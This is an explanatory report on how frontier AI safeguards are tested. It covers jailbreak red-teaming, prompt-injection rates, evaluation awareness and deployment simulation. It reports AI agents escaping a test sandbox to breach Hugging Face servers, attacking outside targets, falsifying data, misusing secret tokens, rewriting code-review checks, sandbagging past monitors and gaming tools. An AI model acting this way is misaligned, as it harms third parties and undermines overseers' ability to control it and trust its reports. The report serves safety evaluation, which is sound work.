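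For such a novice, the assumption is reasonable. Red-teamers also get help that a criminal wouldn't. In Anthropic's public challenge, they received feedback from a grader on whether their answers were good enough, and those who succeeded on the sixth question needed at least 40 rounds of it. A novice with a jailbroken answer may have no way to tell whether it is correct until an experiment fails.

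The assumption is much weaker for skilled attackers. The people OpenAI hired to test GPT-5.3-Codex averaged about 229 hours for each universal jailbreak they found, while the UK AI Security Institute needed about ten to find one. A developer relying on the hired testers' figure would have overestimated the time a more expert group needed by a factor of about 20. For GPT-5.5, the Institute needed six hours, according to CNAS. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes well-resourced attackers, and a result from four private firms is limited evidence about what a state's hackers could do.

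Large numbers of attackers create another problem. Only about 1% of the people who passed the first question in Anthropic's challenge answered all eight, but a popular model has many more users than any challenge has participants. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, everyone else can use it without spending 50 hours finding their own. The average effort needed to find a jailbreak then matters less than how quickly the first person succeeds and how soon the developer notices. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue throughout a model's deployment. Red-teamers would be free to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, though this won't reveal a jailbreak that its finder keeps private.

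Red-teamers may also not try as hard as real attackers. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them for success and dropping those who do much worse than the rest. They also advise against hiring red-teamers who own shares in the developer, since finding a serious jailbreak might delay a release they could profit from.

### Who judges that the safeguards are enough

On 1 September, two days before it published the system card, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The card includes many of the test results, but not the detailed attack scenarios or the severity level at which a jailbreak would have delayed the release. Publishing the scenarios could help attackers, but disclosing how many hours the outside firms spent testing, or how many lesser jailbreaks they found, seems less likely to.

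GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds that the field has no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including false alarms, and describe how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do afterwards. It also recommends separate results for each major version of a deployment. For example, Astra's standard version and its version for vetted defenders permit very different work, so no single score can describe both.

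Even outside testers often depend on the developer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that companies give evaluators different levels of access, often decide what they may test, and don't have to act on the findings. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or uses, and to offer some legal protection to developers that submit to testing and fix the problems found. As an evaluator, SecureBio would probably benefit from such a rule.

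CNAS proposes a larger role for the US government, in which the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and assess their severity. CAISI already tests some safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers examined Fable 5's protections before and after the June fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is an outside opinion, but Anthropic's account includes no measurements that a reader could compare with another model's.

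An organisation provides a better check if it runs its own attacks and lets the results be published. The UK AI Security Institute did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, and its result made the safeguards look much weaker than the hired team's result had. But OpenAI itself still decided whether the remaining safeguards were enough.

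## Why behaviour in tests differs from behaviour in use

OpenAI based that decision on tests, and test conditions differ from those in which people use Astra. Some differences make a model look more dangerous than it is in use. Testers may switch off its safeguards, let it attack an undefended network, or give it credit for written answers about laboratory work that a person would still have to carry out. Other differences make it look less dangerous. A test may last only days, while attackers can spend months, build better tools and learn from one another. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better or worse as a result. Most tests differ from use in several of these ways.

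### Tests that overstate the danger

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network modelled on a company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak path built in for models to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The agent started on a machine connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems, and had to gain control of the research division's Windows computers.

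GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to last much longer.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect public use, because the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other conditions that affect how to interpret the results.

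| Condition in the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Easier than for an ordinary user, but similar for someone with a very good jailbreak |
| Automated protection on each computer, but no security team | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects passwords switched off for technical reasons | Easier |
| Software patches from before September 2026 | Easier than attacking an up-to-date network |
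| A router error that let the agent reach protected systems directly | Easier than AISI intended |
| A small network with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Unclear, since there is less to search but also less to exploit |
| No human guidance, and room for better software and bigger budgets | Harder than for a well-equipped attacker |

The most important difference may be that the tests have no security team. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two organisations by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The testers got into both. Staff at a water facility quickly isolated them and stopped them from going further, while a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. An attack that takes 15 hours gives an attentive team time to respond, but many organisations don't have such a team.

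Zero Energy's result also seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra couldn't break into any fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 39% on the firm's Hard challenges and zero on its Elite ones. But "hardened" can mean different things. An attacker can break into a network by combining small weaknesses in several machines, but breaking into a single well-protected program requires a flaw in that program. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that Astra can plan and complete a long attack without help, but much weaker evidence about its chances against a company with up-to-date software and an alert security team.

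In biology, the largest gap is between answering questions and doing laboratory work. A written question about a failed experiment usually contains the facts needed to answer it, but a novice at the bench has to notice what went wrong, describe it accurately, understand the model's advice and carry it out by hand. So a model could score far above the experts on OpenAI's troubleshooting tests and still help a novice less than its score would lead us to expect.

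Anthropic's 2025 trial came closer to real misuse by asking 24 novices to plan how to obtain a virus, but it didn't test whether they could carry out the plan. The research group Active Site tested practical work in a randomised trial with novices in a laboratory. Such trials are slow, and Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025, more than a year older than Astra. Evidence that an old model gives little practical help can't establish that a new one gives equally little, though evidence of substantial help would be harder to dismiss, since newer models generally know at least as much.

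### Tests that understate the danger

Outside testers often have little time with a model. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of those days. Someone who wants to misuse a released model can keep trying for as long as it is available.

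Test results also depend on how much computing testers allow. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. Chance affects results too. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an earlier AISI attack simulation in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. At that rate, a tester who ran the simulation only once would have had a 70% chance of seeing the model fail.

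Testing with single attempts can also make a model's defences look better than they are, because an attacker who controls a web page can try more than once. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in a web page or file to divert an agent from its task. In OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of them, so 0.21% succeeded. The security firm Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts in a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the attacks differed, repetition may not explain the whole gap between 0.21% and 8.5%.

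People also improve the tools around a model after its release. An agent that gets lost halfway through a task may finish it once someone writes software that keeps better notes, or once a skilled person points out its mistake. AISI didn't measure how much the models in Zero Energy could help a human attacker. An attacker and a model working together could do better than either alone, so testing the model by itself may miss some of the danger.

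A refusal test that checks one request at a time also can't detect a campaign that an attacker has split into harmless-looking steps across sessions and accounts. OpenAI says it made Astra's safeguards better at using context from several conversations, but its September announcement gives no figures for how well this works.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI did this when it replayed tasks its employees had given to coding agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, to predict how those models would behave in use. Apollo looked for the same signs in six artificial scenarios designed to reveal deception and sabotage.

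| Setting | Model | Runs showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Original employee tasks | Several models | 0.76% |
| Replayed employee tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Replayed employee tasks | Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | Astra | 50.6% |

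Astra mentioned a test more than three times as often as Sol on the same replayed tasks, so the two models differ. Comparing either figure with the 0.76% is harder because a mixture of models handled the original tasks. The replay may have contained clues that it wasn't real, or the earlier models may have been less likely to notice or mention a test. OpenAI therefore prefers to measure realism by asking GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real run from a pair. Sol chose Astra's replayed run 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time.

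Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that they didn't provide substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned or misaligned. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified no data in another 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause.

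A good result could mean that Astra avoids deception in general, or that it does so only when it suspects someone is checking. Apollo couldn't tell which, because Astra showed signs of suspicion in up to half of its samples and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo also had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it couldn't check whether Astra had improved on Sol partly by recognising more tests. That is why the table compares Astra with GPT-5.5.

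A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share *a* of its test runs and misbehaves in a share *m* of all runs, its rate in the runs it takes to be real is

m / (1 − a).

If a model misbehaves in 1% of all runs, recognises half of them as tests and never misbehaves in those, its misbehaviour rate in the other half is 2%. If it recognises 95% of them, the rate in the rest is 20%. The correction is small when awareness is moderate, but it grows quickly as awareness approaches 100%.

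OpenAI looked for this effect in its replayed tasks. Across all of them, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. Astra's stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain its improvement.

This check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and includes less incriminating information in it, so 9.6% and 50.6% may both be underestimates. Astra can also do more without written reasoning. When OpenAI told it to do badly on purpose in capability tests, a practice called sandbagging, it could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. A low score from a future model could therefore be harder to trust. However, OpenAI's evidence comes mainly from cases in which it told the model to evade monitoring,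 so it isn't evidence that Astra sandbagged its real capability tests.

OpenAI also distinguishes between a model that only reasons about how it will be graded and one that acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. It calls the second "oversight gaming" and uses another model to look for it. The monitoring model has to infer from written reasoning why the agent acted as it did, and OpenAI acknowledges that this can't establish the cause.

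Making tests look more realistic would help, but clues are hard to remove. In April, AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment and tried to hide where the agent was running. The agent still named the institute, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Bad behaviour that may depend on the test

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse, because it may take more risks if it thinks nothing is real. This makes it hard to interpret AISI's simulated hacking challenges, in which Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. Other AI models simulated the responses to everything Astra did, so it couldn't reach any real systems.

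Astra tended to reason about the limits of its task before breaking them, and did so in every run of a subset that AISI considered likely to produce such behaviour. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes recognising in its reasoning that they were automated.

When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, attacks fell to 2 of 500 runs, which suggests that unclear instructions caused most of the earlier attacks. Alternatively, a model that suspects it is being tested may take extra care to follow a rule that the tester has just emphasised.

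The main uncertainty is whether Astra recognised that its targets were fake when it attacked them. It sometimes noticed real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had recognised that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour on the real internet. AISI is running further experiments to find out.

One good reason not to dismiss the result in the meantime is that models can be wrong about what is real. In earlier incidents, models from other developers incorrectly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. AISI had its own incident in July 2026. Its technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account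 and tried to win over a maintainer of a real open-source project. Its efforts failed, and AISI isn't sure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known case of a test causing harm is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the benchmark without the filters it uses for customers, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could use an internal server to install software packages.

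Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes warning signs that began two months earlier. In May, an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note on the package server asking whether another agent had it. Other agents began using the server as a message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided the run didn't need to stop.

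Heavy agent traffic brought the server down on 4 July, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI blocked the methods they had used and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to reach the internet. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 10 and 13 July, they used accidentally exposed login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

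Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) summarises the company's account, in which the agent increased its privileges and moved through internal systems. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation and had seen the name of OpenAI's package server, so the two companies' accounts support each other.

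The test conditions made this behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the board.

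However, some of the early warning signs came from ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent asked to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files it needed and tried to exploit the package server to get internet access. Customers also give agents tasks with broken links and missing files, so the pressure that led to the break-in can arise outside hacking tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, describing several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

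### Would production safeguards have prevented it?

In its August report, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards in its products "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. On 1 September, it went further and said that, based on retrospective tests, it believed the safeguards "would have prevented" the incident. OpenAI offers three kinds of evidence.

OpenAI found that its misuse classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk answers in ExploitGym. This is convincing evidence that the safeguards would stop a customer who tried to run the same benchmark, because its prompts are open requests for exploits and the filters should block the work near the start. It is weaker evidence that they would stop an agent that attempts a break-in while doing an innocent task. No filter should block a request to fill in a spreadsheet, so the safeguards would have to detect the break-in as the agent attempted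 it.

OpenAI also tested the instructions and software that surround its models in Codex. In preliminary experiments, this setup reduced attacks on out-of-scope systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold compared with the simpler setup OpenAI uses for research models. The remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If agents attacked such systems in 50% of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave attacks in 0.5% of runs. In the real incident, one successful agent could help many others, because the agents shared credentials and methods on the message board.

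The third piece of evidence is that auto-review, which checks certain commands before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run that OpenAI tested. But a recording can't show how a live agent would react to being blocked. The agent might give up or look for another route, as GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally did in OpenAI's later test of refused commands. OpenAI also describes auto-review as a recommendation to customers, so not all of them will have it switched on.

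The evidence makes it likely that the safeguards would have stopped a customer's agent from repeating this attack in Codex. It is easier to support the claim that they would have detected the attack than that they would have prevented it, because someone or something still has to act on an alert. OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. The company didn't introduce its automatic monitor for unauthorised actions by customers' agents until Astra's release in September.

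Even if OpenAI is right, its customer safeguards couldn't have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had removed them on purpose. The safety of a capability test therefore depends on isolating the model and stopping it quickly if it gets out. OpenAI has since blocked direct and indirect internet access from high-risk test environments and now runs risky code inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls.

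Other testers have the same problem. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered reports from two independent testers that OpenAI and Anthropic models had tried to compromise outside systems, sometimes successfully. AISI tightened the security of its test environment. In October, US agencies led by CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary guidance on securing such environments. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

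Tighter isolation can make test results less accurate. An agent without internet access can't download tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may be too low. The model may also be more likely to identify the situation as a test if the environment is obviously sealed.

### The same model in an app and through an API

Test results from one product can also fail to apply to another. OpenAI controls the instructions, tools and permission checks around the model in ChatGPT and Codex, but a developer who uses the same model through the API supplies many of these. The hundredfold reduction in out-of-scope attacks came from Codex's software and instructions, so a developer's agent with a short, generic prompt may get little of that benefit.

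The same is true of the confirmation policy, which OpenAI's own agents have by default. A developer who leaves it out should expect results closer to those OpenAI measured without it, which were much worse for GPT-5.6 Sol but only slightly worse for Astra.

When OpenAI tested how often Astra misleads users about its work, it left out the standard instructions that its own products include to discourage this. The published results therefore overstate how often Astra misleads users in OpenAI's apps. They may be more relevant to API customers, who don't necessarily use the same instructions.

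When OpenAI's monitor stops an agent in ChatGPT or Codex, the user is sometimes given the choice to continue. With certain settings, the monitor can stop an agent in the API without offering that choice, so the API isn't always the less protected option.

A company that builds an agent on Astra therefore can't rely on a figure from the system card unless its setup resembles the one OpenAI tested. If the agent can issue refunds, for example, the company needs to test it with its real instructions and permissions, including cases where a refund fails and the agent has another way to send the money.

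## Using deployment data to revise tests and safeguards

Once people are using a model, its developer can see requests, attacks and failures that the tests didn't include. Developers use these examples to write new tests, retrain classifiers, and find rules that block too much or too little.

### Turning real cases into tests

The simplest method is to collect conversations that existing models handled badly and try the next model on them. OpenAI calls such a collection a Production Benchmark, and it introduced these benchmarks because its models had begun to score so well on older safety tests that the results were no longer very informative. The cases are chosen to be difficult, so failure rates are much higher than in ordinary traffic. Selecting cases this way also tends to favour new models, as it did in OpenAI's automated jailbreak tests of Astra.

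A realistic test of an agent also needs files, tools and permissions. OpenAI used eight sources of test material for Astra's cyber safety scores. Three consist of real chats, three are simulated environments based on records of real work, and two are entirely invented.

Developers can also build tests from incidents inside the company. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks after it took actions its users hadn't approved, then turned the failures into adversarial tests. It found that improving performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This was worth checking because training against an incident might only teach a model to avoid that particular mistake.

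Investigations of misuse help developers test classifiers and build new ones. To test Astra's misuse monitor, OpenAI combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and invented examples of behaviour it hadn't yet seen in use. In August 2025, Anthropic published a threat report about a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier for that kind of activity and shared technical details with the authorities. Publishing such cases helps other developers search their logs for the same methods, but it also shows attackers which methods to abandon.

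Jailbreak reports lead to faster changes. OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit a record of each attack so that staff can reproduce it and fix the weakness. It also has a rapid-response team for jailbreaks found after release, and it uses past reports in its regression tests. A quick fix can be too broad. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report in June also blocked ordinary coding more often.

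All of these methods start with a failure that someone has noticed. To find failures no one has noticed, OpenAI has AI models search past conversations for signs that a user became unhappy, then judge whether something ChatGPT did wrong was the cause. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. This search can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but it is a poor way to find successful misuse, because an attacker who gets a working exploit has no reason to be unhappy.

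### Replaying past tasks with a new model

A collection of hard cases can't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. For that, OpenAI uses deployment simulation, in which a new model takes over real conversations from an earlier model's deployment. OpenAI tested Astra this way before release, in five steps:

1. It selected 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex. In each, the agent had used at least one tool, and OpenAI could recover the conversation and the state of the files.
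2. It kept the conversation up to the user's last message and removed the agent's final turn, which could include many actions.
3. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each produced a new final turn, using the same software that surrounds them in Codex.
4. Another language model simulated the responses from their tools. It could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.
5. OpenAI's monitor looked for misaligned behaviour in each new turn and graded its severity from 0 to 4.

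The tools are simulated because an unreleased agent tested on live systems could cause the kind of harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleting data or leaking a password.

Simulated tools also make the replay less realistic. In an earlier experiment, described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a judge model chose the simulated run as the real one only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after OpenAI gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to outside services. For Astra, the figure was 42.6%, but it isn't directly comparable because the Astra study used a newer model as the judge.

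| Severity of flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (mostly overstated confidence or success) | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 (actions a reasonable user would strongly object to) | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4 (actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan) | 0 | 0 |

Astra very probably did better on these tasks, since chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in severity-3 flags. The estimated reduction of 53% is fairly rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 69% if the flags are independent.

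The 34 flags also show what kinds of failure remain. While investigating duplicate notifications for a user, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another task, it rewrote a script that allowed only reviewed code into production, then tried to deploy an unreviewed branch. Astra also searched for login credentials more often than Sol did, a regression that the overall count doesn't show.

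### How accurate the forecasts have been

Deployment simulation produces a prediction that a developer can check after release. OpenAI published early research on the method in December 2025, then tried it in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It replayed recent conversations from GPT-5.2 Thinking and estimated, for example, that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's responses would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, leaving about 470 violations per million responses before any outside filter acts. OpenAI used these estimates mainly to look for large increases in bad behaviour, which the earlier research had suggested the method could detect.

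In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined the method in more detail. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had already updated the method once since the model's release.

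When a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's collections of difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as well as a coin toss. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a better score on difficult prompts means fewer failures in deployment.

The exact rates were harder to predict. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation was more useful for behaviours that changed considerably, predicting the rate better than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

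The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the result as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers can reduce. The method did better with GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, because OpenAI's automated search found the behaviour when the company later simulated that model's release.

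A correct warning may not show how serious a problem will become. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI reported in GPT-5.6 Sol's system card that the model could be too persistent and take actions users hadn't approved. Many of the examples came from deployment simulation. Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, where the same kind of persistence had much worse consequences than in an ordinary coding task.

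### What zero severe flags can rule out

Neither model received a severity-4 flag in the Astra study. If each task has an independent probability p of producing one, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

With 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on the rate of severity-4 flags is about 55 per million tasks. At a million tasks a day, that rate would produce about 55 flags a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but this sample is too small to establish that.

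The bound covers only behaviour that the monitor would flag. If the monitor catches a share r of the real cases, the bound becomes 3/(rn), which is about 111 per million if the monitor misses half of them. Nobody knows the value of r for severity 4, because OpenAI has seen this flag only in false alarms and invented tests. A high value is harder to assume for Astra because it is better able to keep incriminating details out of its written reasoning.

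Larger samples lower the bound slowly. OpenAI would need three million tasks without a flag to bring it down to one per million. OpenAI says its current method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample the size of the Astra study's would have only about a 24% chance of containing even one example.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the selection. For example, suppose a failure happens once in ten million tasks, and only when the agent has administrator rights, as it does in one task in 1,000. The failure rate among those tasks is one in 10,000. Replaying 100,000 of them should produce about ten failures, whereas 100,000 tasks chosen at random would probably produce none. But the developer has to know which conversations to sample, and a new ability may cause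 failures in situations that earlier users never created.

### Employees and other users

The Astra study used only OpenAI employees, and the company considers it more useful for predicting risks inside OpenAI than outside. Its staff know the tools well and mostly work on the company's own code, with its permissions and security controls. A small business, by contrast, might give an agent access to its bank account and customer records without having anyone on staff who could spot a dangerous command. Few OpenAI employees are likely to try to misuse the model, so the study also provides little evidence about attackers.

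The ChatGPT study included outside users but left out many of those most relevant to agents. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, API and Codex traffic, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. They also used data only from people who let OpenAI use it to improve its models.

The replays also cover only one turn. A real user might notice a mistake and stop the agent, or might approve the mistake and make another more likely. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but their experiments were preliminary and covered only chat.

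Outside researchers have even less data, because companies keep their logs private. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, explored a substitute, WildChat, which is a public set of conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could therefore use public chats to spot large differences between models, but probably not to check a company's exact figures. WildChat is also little help with coding agents, because it contains ordinary chats.

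### What the logs leave out

A company's records of misuse consist mostly of the misuse it has detected. If a classifier flags 100 attacks in June and 60 in July, there may have been fewer attacks, or attackers may have learned to evade the classifier. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations rarely shows which happened. If 1,000 of 100 million unflagged conversations are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain none.

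Comparing two detectors can give a rough estimate of how many attacks both missed. If one finds 80 attacks, another finds 60, and 40 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 40 = 120. Together they found 100 different attacks, so they missed about 20. This assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently. If the same disguise works against both, the real total is higher.

Safeguards also change how people behave. An attacker whose requests fail may reword them, open another account or switch to another company's model. Legitimate users adapt too. If a biologist stops asking Fable about viruses after the classifier blocks several of their questions, the number of false alarms falls even though the classifier hasn't improved. The logs then understate how much the safeguard hinders legitimate work.

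Some conversations are never logged. Under a zero-data-retention agreement, a company promises a business customer that it will delete prompts and responses once it has processed each request. Safeguards can still check every request as it arrives, but nobody can later search the traffic for patterns, find the start of an attack or test a new classifier on it.

### Thirty days of customer data

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering business customers zero data retention for its most capable models and began keeping their data for 30 days. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each may look like an ordinary failed request, but together they are clearly an attack. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be invisible in any single request. Anthropic also wanted the data to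 find false alarms, and promised not to train new Claude models on it.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and each access goes into a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless a system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. Thirty days may be long enough to expose most hacking campaigns, but Anthropic's 2025 threat model for weapons of mass destruction involved a novice seeking help over weeks or months. If nothing triggers a flag in the first month, Anthropic will have deleted the early requests by the time later ones look suspicious.

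According to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, many businesses objected that the new policy made it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. Banks, law firms and drug companies must follow rules about who may see certain records, and Anthropic's promise to handle data carefully may not satisfy those rules. A thief could also steal stored sensitive data, or a court could demand it.

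In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI tried to avoid the conflict by keeping its zero-retention offer and previewing a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details, so outsiders couldn't check how the system would do this. It also notes that, even under zero retention, OpenAI already keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

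Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a different compromise. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which a business can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse across a rolling window of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers.

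This works well when the customer is the victim, for instance if someone steals an employee's password and uses the account for hacking, but less well when the customer is the attacker, who then receives the warning. Anthropic may also learn less, because unless customers share the flagged conversations, it can't easily tell which flags were wrong or use them to improve its classifiers.

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from the autumn. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The live classifiers still check this traffic, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

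Companies can also protect privacy by studying large groups of conversations without reading each one. Anthropic introduced a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The tool then groups similar summaries, describes each group and discards groups with too few users, so that analysts see only general patterns. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam that looked harmless one conversation at a time, and to find false alarms, including flagged requests for help with CVs. But discarding small groups can hide a lone attacker with an unusual request, and any such tool still has to process the conversations before a company deletes them.

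### Loosening and tightening the rules

Evidence from real use is often better at showing that a safeguard is too strict than that it is too weak. Blocked users complain, and reviewers can sample flags to see how many were mistakes. When a safeguard misses an attack, there may be no complaint and no flag. Developers therefore often learn about missed attacks from outsiders, as Anthropic did from Amazon's researchers.

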